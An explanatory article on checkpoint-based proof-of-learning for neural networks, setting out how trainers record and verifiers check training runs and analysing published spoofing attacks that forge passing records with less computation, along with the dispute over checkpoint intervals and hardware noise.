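# Spoofing attacks on checkpoint-based proof-of-learning and their lessons for chained training proofs

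## What is a checkpoint-based proof of learning, and what is it meant to prove?

Proof-of-learning (PoL) is a way for someone who holds a machine-learning model to try to show that they trained it. The trainer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a log of the data and settings used in between. A checker later repeats some of the logged steps and compares the results with the saved copies. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed the method for neural networks in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

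A trained neural network is a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Proof of learning addresses the problem that the weights alone don't identify who computed them. This matters in an ownership dispute, where a company finds its leaked or stolen model in the hands of someone who claims to have made it. It also matters when a model's owner uses outside machines for part of the training, since a faulty machine or dishonest operator may send back weights that did not come from the agreed computation. In both cases one party, the prover, claims to have done the training, and another, the verifier, has to check the claim.

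PoL's guarantee soon failed, when other researchers forged records with much less computation than training takes. PoL is still a useful starting point because later schemes, including cryptographic ones, have to handle the same record and the same claims.

### Training as a series of steps

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them a little at a time. At each step the computer takes a small group of training examples, a batch, and measures how far the model's outputs on them are from the right answers. This measure is the loss. The computer then works out the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The procedure is stochastic gradient descent, and one step of it is

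Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁)

where Wₜ stands for the weights after step t, L for the average loss over the batch, and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the move. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. With S steps in an epoch and E epochs, training takes T = E · S steps.

Jia and colleagues tested PoL on two image classifiers, which will serve as the running example. They trained ResNet-20 to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into 10 classes, and the deeper ResNet-50 to sort those in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images. With batches of 128 images, an epoch takes 390 steps, so 200 epochs take 78,000 steps.

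A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Engineers commonly save one per epoch so that they can resume after a crash or go back to the most accurate version. The weights after each training step depend only on the weights before it, the batch and the settings (which for some optimisers include a little stored state). Anyone who has a checkpoint, the batches that came after it and the settings can therefore repeat the steps and should arrive at the next checkpoint, though in practice the result is only close to it.

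### Why a repeated step gives slightly different weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after nearly every operation, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in 16-bit arithmetic with the numbers 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding 65504 and −65504 first, then 1, gives 1. Adding 1 to −65504 first gives −65503, which the format cannot hold, so the result is rounded back to −65504, and adding 65504 then gives 0.

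Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training, split long sums among many parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces differently. Badash and colleagues ran one four-term multiplication on two NVIDIA chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. A single device will typically repeat its result, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), but two chip designs need not use the same routine for the same multiplication. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which is getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which is getting the same result bit for bit on different hardware. The "deterministic mode" of common training software provides only determinism.

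These differences are tiny in one step, but each step starts from the result of the one before, so they grow over thousands of steps. To measure the growth, Jia and colleagues repeated training from the same initial weights with the same batches and settings. They compared the resulting gap with a reference distance, d_ref, which is the distance between two models of the same design trained independently, from different initial weights and with different batches. For ResNet-20, d_ref was about 71.4 in ℓ2 distance, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers. The normalised reproduction error is the largest gap between logged and recomputed weights, divided by d_ref. At a value of 1, the repeated run is as far from the original as an independently trained model would be.

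For ResNet-20, the error was about 0.001 for single steps and 0.955 for the whole run of 78,000 steps. Deterministic mode reduced the whole-run error to 0.569, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. For ResNet-50, it did not reduce the error at all. Fang, Jia and colleagues report in a later blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, that the original experiments made the records on one machine and checked them on another, and that they could get errors ten times smaller only by using the same machine for both. This helps explain why deterministic mode had so little effect.

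A verifier in 2021 therefore could not check a claim by retraining the whole model and comparing the final results, because even an honest prover's model would differ from the retrained one almost as much as an unrelated model would. But repeating a short stretch of training gave results close enough to compare, and PoL relies on this.

Exact repetition across different hardware has since become possible. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained at higher precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results and shared the rounding decisions with the verifier. They reproduced training of ResNet-50 and the language model GPT-2 exactly on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step, bit for bit, on an ordinary processor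 or on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU. Their training ran about five times slower than a well-optimised conventional version. I don't expect most developers to accept that slowdown, so a verifier of an ordinary training run still has to allow for some error.

### What the prover records

The PoL record consists of four lists, indexed by training step:

- **Weights.** The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and leaves the entries in between empty. The number k is the checkpointing interval.
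- **Batch indices.** These identify the training examples in each batch.
- **Data signatures.** For each batch the prover computes a short fingerprint of the examples themselves.
- **Settings.** These include the learning rate, the optimiser, the loss, the model's architecture and the method for choosing the initial weights.

The data signatures matter most when the training data is private, because the prover can then hand over only the examples the verifier asks for. If nothing tied the prover to particular data beforehand, a dishonest prover could publish a record first and make up data to fit it afterwards.

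The signatures partly serve as a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes data or weights. A commitment should be binding, so that its maker cannot later open it to different contents, and hiding, so that nobody can learn the contents from the value alone. In the formal definition given in lecture slides from TU Graz, an attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of opening one commitment to two different contents, and can correctly guess which of two messages it contains barely more than half the time.

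When training ends, the prover encrypts the whole record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp or on a public ledger. Encryption stops a thief from copying the record along with the model, and the timestamp prevents the thief from republishing the record and claiming to have been first.

Storage is the main burden on the prover, who must keep E · S / k checkpoints. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which take up a little over 1 megabyte in the usual 32-bit format. Saving one checkpoint per epoch (k = 390) takes about 0.2 gigabytes for the full run, and saving one every ten steps takes about 8.4 gigabytes. Jia and colleagues halved the storage needed by saving the weights in 16-bit format, which added very little error.

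### How the verifier checks the record

The verifier first checks the initial weights. If the prover claims a random start, the weights in each layer should look like a draw from the distribution named in the settings, which must be on a public list of accepted distributions. Jia and colleagues check this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and the claimed one. If any layer fails, the verifier rejects the record. Without this test, a thief could present stolen weights as a random start, train them for a few more steps, and have a correct record of those steps.

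The test detects even a small amount of training. At a significance level of 0.01, ResNet-20 failed it after 7 training steps on average, when its validation accuracy was 10.5%, compared with 10% for random guessing. ResNet-50 failed after a single step. Many real models start from a pre-trained model, which could never pass the test, so the prover must supply a separate PoL for it.

The verifier then repeats only some stretches of training, because repeating all of them would take as much computation as the original training. In top-Q checking, it measures the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and selects the Q largest changes in every epoch, on the assumption that honest training moves in small steps, while a forger who splices two unrelated runs together leaves a large jump at the join.

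For each selected stretch, the verifier checks the data against the signatures, loads the checkpoint Wₜ, and carries out k training steps with the logged batches and settings. The result is the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, W′ₜ₊ₖ. The stretch passes if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where d is a distance such as ℓ2 and δ is the tolerance, the largest gap that the verifier will accept. One failure is enough to reject the whole record.

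The value of δ must be larger than the reproduction error of honest training, or the verifier will reject honest provers. It must also be smaller than d_ref, or the weights of an unrelated model would pass. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, call for a δ far below d_ref. The verifier must fix δ before the check begins, and the right value depends on the hardware, the architecture, the data, the learning settings and k. Jia and colleagues suggest the average size of a few training updates as a rule of thumb. Fang and colleagues point out that nobody has a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, so the verifier cannot find the best setting.

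The verifier repeats E · Q · k steps in total, a fraction Qk/S of the training, so its work grows with the checkpointing interval k. With k = 10 and Q = 1, it repeats 2,000 of the 78,000 steps in the running example, or 2.6%. With one checkpoint per epoch, it would have to repeat all 78,000, even at Q = 1. A larger k also lets errors build up for longer, which requires a larger δ. A smaller k is therefore better for the verifier, but it requires the prover to store more checkpoints. Fang and colleagues stress that the verifier should set k.

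Even a check that takes little compute can expose a lot of data. Jia and colleagues give the share of the dataset the verifier can expect to see as 1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ. For k = 10 and Q = 1, this is more than 99%, because the selected batches differ from epoch to epoch. Withholding the data until the verifier asks for it therefore delays disclosure but prevents little of it.

A record is valid if every step in it follows from the previous checkpoint, the stated data and the stated settings. Passing the check is a weaker condition, because the verifier checks only a sample of steps and accepts errors up to δ. A spoof is a record that passes but takes fewer resources to make than honest training.

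*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap can be. It adapts PoL's check to scientific work, testing randomly chosen stretches of 50 steps. It measures error relative to how far the weights moved during the stretch, and sets the tolerance by repeating parts of the verifier's own training run. For a small image classifier, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the run. In one simulated fraud, the cheat computed only 35 of the 50 steps in a stretch, but the stretch passed because its error of 0.58 was below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

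### Three claims in one record

People who present a PoL record usually want it to establish several things. Jia and colleagues wanted it to show that the prover had spent the computation and carried it out correctly, and they also offered it as a way to settle who owns a model. The evidence for each of these three claims is different.

The claim of correct computation is that the logged steps lead from the initial weights to the final ones. Repeating steps tests this directly, though the verifier repeats only a sample of them and accepts differences within a set tolerance. This claim may be all that matters to a model owner who has hired outside workers, since the owner wants usable weights and does not care who else might have produced them.

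The claim of work is that the prover used about as much computation as training requires. The verifier never observes that computation and can infer it from the record only if there is no way to make a passing record with less. Jia and colleagues write this requirement as E[C_T] ≤ E[C_A], where E is the expected value, C_T is the computation used by honest training, and C_A is the computation used by any other strategy. The inequality must hold for every such strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet.

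Precedence is the claim that this prover trained the model first and did not build the record afterwards from a copied model. Fang and colleagues treat establishing it as a separate role of the scheme from checking that the updates are valid. Repeating training steps cannot establish precedence, because a correct computation looks the same no matter who ran it or when. The timestamp helps, but it shows only that the record existed by a certain date. An owner who published promptly can point to the earlier date, but one who never published could lose to a thief with a good enough spoof. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) says that a secure scheme of this kind should distinguish honest training records from forged ones.

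Ownership in the everyday sense is broader still, but a PoL concerns only one exact set of weights. Jia and colleagues concede that it cannot connect the original model to a new one that a competitor trains to imitate its answers.

Cryptographers use a stricter standard, called soundness. A proof system is sound if a verifier who follows the rules has at most a stated, tiny probability of accepting a false statement, whatever the prover tries. Many practical systems guarantee this only against provers with limited computing power. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) and the ZKProof community reference call those systems "arguments" and reserve "proof", in the strict sense, for systems that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

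PoL has no guarantee of this kind. Nguyen and colleagues bound the success rate of one sort of fraud in their own variant. If a cheat skips 10% of a run and the verifier checks ten stretches that the cheat could not predict, the fraud passes at most about 35% of the time. That bound covers only skipped stretches that fail when the verifier repeats them. Against a forger who designs the record to survive repetition, Jia and colleagues relied on the argument that working out a passable history for a finished model would take at least as much computation as training it.

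## Why did its authors expect forgery to cost as much as training?

PoL borrows from proof-of-work, in which a computer shows that it has done work by answering a puzzle that is hard to solve but easy to check. Such puzzles depend on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. Fang and colleagues say PoL rests on the hypothesis that gradient steps play a similar role. Jia and colleagues supported this with two theorems about randomness, a conjecture about running training backwards, and tests of a few forgeries.

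### What the forger knows and wants

Jia and colleagues assumed a well-informed forger who has the final weights, the architecture, the loss function, the optimiser and the other settings, and who can also read and modify the training data. The forger lacks the randomness of the original run, meaning its initial weights, batch order, random seeds and hardware noise. Chang and colleagues later assumed a stronger forger who also knows the seed.

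The paper sorts forgeries into four categories:

| Category | The forged record | The model at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | Identical to the original trainer's | The stolen weights |
| Stochastic | Valid, but different from the original | The stolen weights |
| Structurally correct | Invalid, but passes verification | The stolen weights |
| Distillation-based | Valid | A modified model that performs equally well |

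Jia and colleagues' cost requirement covers all four, including invalid records that pass verification. Later papers apply the labels differently. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, call their forgeries stochastic, but Fang and colleagues classify them as structurally correct because honest training could not have produced the logged steps.

### Why nobody can recreate the exact record

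The argument against retraining-based forgery starts from hardware noise. Jia and colleagues add a noise term, zₜ, to the usual training step:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ) + zₜ

They assume that the noise at each step is independent of the noise at other steps and follows the same distribution. So once the batches are fixed, the next weights depend only on the current weights and a fresh draw of noise.

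Entropy measures how uncertain a random outcome is. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), it is H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit when the logarithm is base 2. In the noisy training step, someone who knows W₀ is uncertain about W₁ only because of the noise z₀, so H(W₁ | W₀) = H(z₀). Every later step adds the same amount, so the entropy of a training run grows linearly with the number of steps, which is the first theorem.

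If entropy grows linearly, the number of likely paths grows exponentially. If the noise added only one bit per step, the 78,000 steps of the running example would allow 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ paths, a number with more than 23,000 digits. Retraining would then have practically no chance of reproducing the original path, even with the same starting weights and batches.

The second theorem applies the same reasoning in reverse. For someone who knows Wₜ and wants the weights before it,

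H(Wₜ₋₁ | Wₜ) = H(z₀) + H(η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) | Wₜ)

The extra term is the uncertainty about which gradient led to Wₜ. It is zero only if Wₜ uniquely determines that gradient. Otherwise, the backward path is more uncertain than the forward one. Jia and colleagues suspected that several training paths pass through the same weights, but they left the question to future work.

The assumptions about noise are open to challenge. Fang and colleagues call it an oversimplification to treat the noise as identically distributed throughout training, and Zhang and colleagues observed larger reproduction errors early in training than late. Noise is also less inevitable than the theorem implies. Jia and colleagues themselves expected that a different kind of random-number generator might remove most of it, and Srivastava and colleagues replicated training exactly across three GPU types, which shows that a trainer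 can control it. Without noise, H(z₀) is zero and the first theorem predicts no growth. Exact recreation would still be hard, because the forger would have to guess the initial weights and the batch order.

The more serious limitation is that the theorems concern the number of paths and give no lower bound on the computation needed to find one. A forger who wants any valid record for the stolen weights benefits from a large number of paths, because any of them would work.

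More than one training record may fit the same checkpoints. In data forging, a model owner keeps the real checkpoints but replaces some of the batches with others that give nearly the same gradients, for instance to hide the use of copyrighted images. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) found that existing attacks leave errors often several orders of magnitude larger than hardware noise, so a careful verifier can detect them. They also asked whether two different batches can give exactly the same gradient. For fully connected networks, infinitely many batches may do so if the inputs can be any real numbers. Finding one with legal pixel values and labels is much harder, and they conjecture that it may be computationally infeasible even for a model as simple as logistic regression.

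### Running training backwards

A forger who wants a different but valid record could start at the stolen weights and undo one training step at a time. Undoing a step means finding the Wₜ₋₁ that satisfies

Wₜ₋₁ − Wₜ − η · ∇L(Wₜ₋₁) = 0

The forger cannot recover Wₜ₋₁ by computing the gradient at Wₜ and adding it back, because the update used the gradient at the unknown earlier weights. Neural networks are highly non-linear, and no known formula solves the equation for them, so the forger has to guess Wₜ₋₁, evaluate the left-hand side, and improve the guess until the result is close to zero. The forger may use any batch for this, since the original order is unknown.

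Each evaluation requires a gradient, which accounts for most of the computation in a training step. A numerical method needs at least one evaluation to check its answer, so undoing T steps takes at least about as much computation as running them. Jia and colleagues chose Newton–Krylov, the equation-solving method that converged fastest of three they tried on a very small model. In practice, with LeNet5, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, it needed at least ten times as many evaluations as there were steps.

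They conjectured, but could not prove in general, that inverting a training sequence with numerical root-finding methods always takes at least as much computation as training the same model. The conjecture does not cover other ways of making a record.

A forger could try to save work by taking fewer, larger steps backwards. Jia and colleagues tested this by inverting 50 steps of LeNet5 at different learning rates, starting from a model trained for five epochs. At learning rates above 0.0001, the error grew quickly after a few steps, so the records were no longer valid.

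They also inverted 50 steps of the two larger image classifiers and checked the resulting records, which had a checkpoint at every step. The normalised reproduction error in ℓ2 distance was 0.016 for ResNet-50 and 0.048 for ResNet-20, compared with about 0.001 for an honest single step of ResNet-20. The tolerance of 0.008 that Fang and colleagues used in later experiments would reject both records, but a loose enough tolerance would accept them.

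Even an accurate inversion has to end at weights that look random. Jia and colleagues tested this by inverting 50 steps from models that had trained for only 50, which ideally would recover the initial weights. They then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The smallest p-value was about 10⁻²⁸ for ResNet-20 and zero to the precision reported for ResNet-50. The average for ResNet-20 was 0.044, which would pass at the 0.01 level, but a single failing layer is enough for rejection. This is good evidence against plain inversion, but it doesn't rule out forging forwards, because the forger can then draw genuinely random initial weights with almost no computation.

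### Working forwards towards the stolen weights

The simplest forward forgery joins two genuine training runs. The forger trains a new model from a random start for a small number of steps, s, and reaches weights W′ₛ. Separately, the forger trains the stolen model W_T for one more epoch, which gives a slightly different model of similar accuracy. The forged record is the short run followed by the extra epoch. It starts from properly random weights and ends at a useful model, and its only false step is the jump from W′ₛ to W_T.

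Jia and colleagues built such records for both image classifiers, with a checkpoint at every step, and measured the jump for different values of s. It was always about as large as the reference distance, d_ref, and much larger than any honest update in the record. A verifier who checks only the largest update in each epoch will therefore find it, using 200 training steps for a 200-epoch record. Checking 200 randomly chosen updates instead has only a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. This result is the main experimental support for top-Q checking.

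It depends on the forger's jump remaining the largest update. Jia and colleagues recognised that a forger who knows Q, or faces a small Q, can add Q or more legitimate updates with a very large learning rate to every epoch. The verifier then uses all its checks on those updates. Fang and colleagues later built a working attack that exploits this weakness. Jia and colleagues suggested a larger Q, additional random checks, or periodic tests of the model's accuracy, since huge updates would probably reduce it. They did not test these remedies against such a forger.

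The forger can also try to avoid the jump by steering a new training run towards the stolen weights. One way is to add a penalty to the loss:

loss = L + d(W′ₜ, W_T)

Training then reduces the distance to W_T along with the ordinary loss. Jia and colleagues reply that the record would have to disclose this loss function, which contains the final weights before training has reached them. The verifier would reject it because it accepts only known training methods. Chang and colleagues consider this defence hard to apply when the prover submits the training method as an executable program, because the verifier may not be able to tell what the program does. Submitting readable code would help, but the verifier would then have to reimplement it.

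A forger might instead hide the penalty in the training data, by altering the images until ordinary training moves the model towards W_T. Jia and colleagues argued that gradient-based methods cannot do this, because the derivative of d(W′ₜ, W_T) with respect to the images is zero. Gradient-free methods needed far more evaluations than training itself. But the derivative is zero only because W′ₜ stands for the weights before the step. The weights after the step depend on the images through the gradient, and a forger can differentiate that dependence with extra computation. Zhang and colleagues based their attacks on such derivatives.

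### Valid records and accepted records

The expectation that forgery would take as much computation as training has held up fairly well for valid records. Fang and colleagues looked for a valid path from a new random start to a stolen model using less computation than training, and did not find one. In one test, they took a training step on each example in the training set separately and measured whether it brought the new model closer to the stolen one. No example did, either at the random start or after 200 epochs of training on the stolen model's labels, so reordering the real data is unlikely to work. In another test, they gave the forger an optimiser designed to approach the stolen weights by combining past updates. The distance fell steadily, but it was still far from zero after as much computation as honest training.

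Fang and colleagues believe that no current method can forge a valid record for a deep network with less computation than training takes. Proving that no such method can exist would require knowing whether access to a trained model helps a forger find a path to it that takes less computation. That is an open problem in learning theory.

However, a forger does not need a valid record, and the 2021 argument is much weaker against invalid ones. It assumes that the only realistic ways to produce a series of checkpoints are forwards by training and backwards by inversion. But a forger can also choose all the checkpoints first without computing any gradients, for example by spacing them evenly along a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights. The forger can then look for data or settings that make the steps between them pass.

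The comparison also assumes that the forged record has as many steps as the real run. If the record is shorter, the bound of one gradient per step no longer means that forgery takes as much computation as training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the verifier's procedure accepts a record of a different length, so a forger can claim far fewer than 78,000 steps. Jia and colleagues considered shorter records when they tested inversion at larger learning rates, but not for checkpoints made in other ways.

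Proof-of-learning also differs from a proof-of-work puzzle in accepting errors up to a tolerance δ, while the puzzle accepts only an exact solution. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues have argued that a verifier should accept no error, since floating-point operations are deterministic. Suliman and colleagues answer that zero error is often impossible without the original hardware and software.

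Chang and colleagues later stated the kind of assumption this argument needs. They assumed that finding data that make a training step produce a chosen change in the weights takes at least as much computation as running the step, unless the step produces that change whatever the data are. They justified this by noting that checking an answer usually takes less computation than finding one. The exception matters because the forger also supplies the settings, and with a small enough learning rate, every batch leaves the weights almost unchanged.

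## How can altered training data make false checkpoints pass?

Zhang and colleagues tried to make false checkpoints pass by slightly altering the training images. Of their three attacks, Attack I failed in their tests and Attacks II and III passed. The researchers who proposed PoL dispute how well the latter two would work against a careful verifier.

PoL's threat model allows the forger to modify the data, but the attacks also rely on the verifier not knowing the real dataset, since comparing the files would expose the changes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that share patient data but train their own diagnostic models. If one hospital steals the other's model, both can produce a training record and a dataset, and the verifier has no reference copy of the data to check against.

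The technique comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker finds them by calculating how the loss depends on each pixel and adjusting the pixels accordingly. Zhang and colleagues instead adjust the pixels to control the weight update. They drew on an earlier attack, Deep Leakage from Gradients, which reconstructs private training images from a shared gradient by altering a dummy image until it produces the same gradient.

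### Attack I: one batch for the whole jump

In Attack I, the forger draws random initial weights and trains normally for a short time on the real data, reaching weights W. All these steps are honest. The last step has to jump from W to the stolen weights W_T, so the forger takes one batch of images X and looks for a perturbation R that minimises

d(W − η · ∇L(W; X + R), W_T) + d(R, 0)

The first term is the distance remaining after one training step on the altered batch. The second keeps the changes to the images small. The forger stops when the step lands within δ of W_T.

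To improve R, the forger must know how the training step changes when a pixel changes. The step contains a derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, so this requires a second derivative, which takes extra computation. Attack I needs it for only one batch, and the forged record can be much shorter than the real training run, so the forgery would take very little computation if the search succeeded quickly.

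Attack I did not succeed. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues gave it about as much time as honest training took (4,591 seconds against 4,607), but the forged record still had a normalised reproduction error of 0.2796 in ℓ2 distance, compared with 0.0333 for an honest record. On CIFAR-100, the error was 0.6552 for the forged record and 0.3330 for the honest one. Fang and colleagues could not get their own version of the attack to converge.

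Fang and colleagues explain the failure by counting dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, while an update to ResNet-20 has about 270,000. Each pixel value must also be a whole number from 0 to 255. Altered images can therefore produce only a tiny subset of all possible updates, and the one the forger needs is unlikely to be among them.

This argument counts a single image, but Attack I alters a whole batch. With 128 images, the forger can adjust 393,216 numbers, more than the number of weights in ResNet-20, so the count alone does not rule out a solution for that model. The argument is more convincing for ResNet-50, which has over 20 million weights.

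Having enough adjustable pixel values does not guarantee a solution either, because those values have limits and affect the update in a complicated way. The size of the jump is probably a bigger obstacle. The distance from a briefly trained model to the stolen one is close to d_ref, or about 71 for ResNet-20. At a learning rate of 0.1, one plain gradient step would need a gradient of length 710 to cover that distance, while unaltered CIFAR-10 batches gave gradients of length about 8 in a later test by Zhang and colleagues. Both groups' failed searches are stronger evidence against Attack I than the dimension count, though they do not prove that no suitable batch exists.

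### Attack II: many small gaps

Attack II replaces the one large jump with many gaps, each smaller than the tolerance. The forger chooses every checkpoint in advance and alters the data so that training barely changes the weights. When the verifier loads a checkpoint and repeats k steps, the result stays close to that checkpoint. The next recorded checkpoint is also close to it, so the difference between the result and the record is within the tolerance and the check passes.

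For this to work with a short record, the initial weights must look random and still lie near the stolen ones. Zhang and colleagues do this by sorting. The forger draws one random value for each of the model's weights from an accepted distribution, then puts the largest value in the position of the largest stolen weight, the second largest in the position of the second largest, and so on. Suppose the stolen weights are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1, and the random values are −0.2, 0.4 and 0.05. In their original order, the two lists are 1.03 apart in ℓ2 distance. Rearranging the random values to 0.4, −0.2 and 0.05 reduces this to 0.32, and no other order brings them closer.

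The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not depend on the order of the values, so the sorted list gets the same score as the original draw. The forger can pass the test in every layer by sorting within each layer.

The forger then places the remaining checkpoints at equal distances between the initial weights W₀ and the stolen weights W_T. Let D be the distance between W₀ and W_T, and T′ the number of steps that the forged record claims. The record has T′/k stretches, so neighbouring checkpoints are kD/T′ apart. If each step on altered data moves the weights by at most γ, the verifier's error for a stretch is at most

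kγ + kD/T′

The stretch passes if this sum is at most δ. Claiming more steps brings the checkpoints closer together and reduces the error, but the forger then has more batches to alter.

To make γ small, the forger perturbs each batch until its gradient nearly vanishes, minimising

d(∇L(W; X + R), 0) + d(R, 0)

Getting a small gradient is much easier than Attack I, which needs one particular gradient. A model usually has a small gradient on examples that it already classifies correctly and confidently, so the forger can alter the images to reduce the loss on the batch, whereas ordinary training reduces it by changing the weights. The altered images make the model more confident in the right label, unlike adversarial examples, which push it towards a wrong one. The sample images that Zhang and colleagues print look the same before and after the alteration.

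On CIFAR-10, altering the batches reduced their average loss from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared length of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12. This took 10 rounds of optimisation according to the paper's text, but 20 according to the caption of the table with these figures. The number of rounds affects how much computation the attack needs, which Zhang and colleagues calculate using 10.

The forged training makes no real progress towards the stolen model. The checkpoints move from W₀ to W_T entirely through errors that the verifier tolerates. Each check restarts from a logged checkpoint, so the verifier never adds these errors together. Top-Q checking does not catch the forgery, because even the largest gap is below δ.

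Jia and colleagues suggested testing the accuracy of the intermediate models as an extra safeguard. To pass this test, Zhang and colleagues make the checkpoints from noisy copies of the stolen model, with a lot of noise early in the record and less later. Accuracy then rises through the forged record much as it does in honest training.

### Attack III: all the batches in a stretch at once

In Attack II, the forger alters the k batches in each stretch one after another. Attack III saves work by altering them together. The forger calculates all k gradients at the first checkpoint of the stretch, combines them into one large step with learning rate kη, and perturbs the images until this step lands close enough to the next checkpoint.

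The verifier will take k ordinary steps instead, and will calculate each gradient at slightly different weights. The forger can get away with the shortcut because the weights hardly move during the stretch. Let α be an upper bound on the length of the gradient and β an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. If the large step lands within γ − σ of the next checkpoint, where σ is a safety margin, Zhang and colleagues bound the verifier's error by

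‖W′ₜ₊ₖ − Wₜ₊ₖ‖ ≤ η²αβ(k − 1)(k − 2)/2 + γ − σ

The first term bounds the difference between one large step and k small ones. Before the verifier uses batch i, the weights have moved by at most (i − 1)ηα. This changes the gradient by at most β times that distance, and the resulting step by at most η²αβ(i − 1). Summing over all k batches gives a factor of k(k − 1)/2. The published bound has (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 instead, which seems to leave out one step of movement. For k = 100, the factors are 4,950 and 4,851, so the difference has little practical effect.

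Zhang and colleagues measured averages of 0.03 for α and 0.025 for β. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first term would be about 0.04 for k = 100. The honest error of 0.0333 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a distance of about 2.4, so the shortcut would add very little. This is only a rough guide because the bound requires maximum values, not averages. The bound also assumes a smooth loss function, but the ReLU functions in a standard ResNet have kinks.

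### How many forged steps worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on the same two image classifiers as Jia and colleagues, with k = 100. They added a ResNet-18 trained on 13,000 images from ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the forged record had smaller errors than an honest one in all four distance measures and took less time to make. The error limit sets a minimum number of forged steps, and the time limit sets a maximum.

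| Dataset and model | Honest steps | Attack II | Attack III |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 78,000 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 78,000 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 20,200 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The narrow range for Attack II on CIFAR-100 leaves little room for error. Fang and colleagues also found that the attacks performed much worse on CIFAR-100, even after extensive tuning.

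Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier could not stop the attacks by requiring a minimum number of steps, because forged records can be about as long as real ones. Their results support this for Attack III on the ImageNet subset, where the forged record has 18,000 steps and the honest one has 20,200. On the other two datasets, the longest worthwhile forgery has less than 8% of the honest number of steps. A verifier who knew roughly how long such models take to train could reject those records, but PoL sets no minimum.

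The forger does not need the owner's training images. A verifier with two competing records might compare the datasets and notice that one is a slightly altered copy of the other. To avoid this detection, Zhang and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into two halves with no images in common. They trained the honest model on one half and forged a record from the other, and Attacks II and III still worked. Suliman and colleagues point out that if two passing records for one model list different training examples, the model appears both to have used and not to have used some of them.

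### The dispute over k and hardware

Fang and colleagues, whose group proposed PoL, accepted that the scheme had weaknesses but challenged these results. They argue that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak version of PoL by letting the forger, not the verifier, choose the checkpointing interval. With k = 100 on CIFAR-100, they say, the tolerance was 0.1, so a model could drift by a tenth of d_ref in one interval and still pass.

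The original paper does not make clear who should set k. Jia and colleagues list k among the inputs to the prover's procedure and discuss it mainly as a way to save storage. They also report that saving a checkpoint about once per epoch keeps the error well below d_ref. An epoch has 390 steps, so k = 100 is fairly strict by that standard. Fang and colleagues are still right that a claimant should not choose how strict the check will be. But in an ownership dispute, training ends before the verifier gets involved, so the verifier can control k only through a rule published in advance.

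Fang and colleagues report in their blog post that Attack II failed on CIFAR-100 when they reduced k to 10, and in their paper that it did not converge when they reduced both k and δ by a factor of ten. They explain that software often adds small constants to a model's calculations for numerical stability, which keeps the gradient from reaching zero even when the prediction is perfect. A small enough tolerance would then expose the remaining movement in the weights.

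This explanation is incomplete. Both terms in the error bound for Attack II are proportional to k, so dividing k and δ by ten leaves the limit on movement per step unchanged, and a gradient that was small enough before should still be small enough. In another experiment in the same paper, Fang and colleagues reproduced Attack II on both CIFAR datasets, and its errors stayed below a tolerance of 0.008 even though the verifier checked every update. That tolerance is tighter than the 0.01 obtained by dividing 0.1 by ten. So a small tolerance does not always defeat the attack, and the failure at k = 10 may depend on how the optimisation was set up.

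A smaller k also requires honest provers to store more data. At k = 10, the 7,800 checkpoints of a ResNet-50, each with about 24 million weights, would take up roughly 750 gigabytes in 32-bit format.

The second objection is that Zhang and colleagues may have made and checked their records on the same machine. Fang and colleagues suspect this in the blog post because even the honest records in Zhang and colleagues' tests had errors about ten times smaller than those in the original PoL paper. When they wrote the post, they had not received the code they needed to check.

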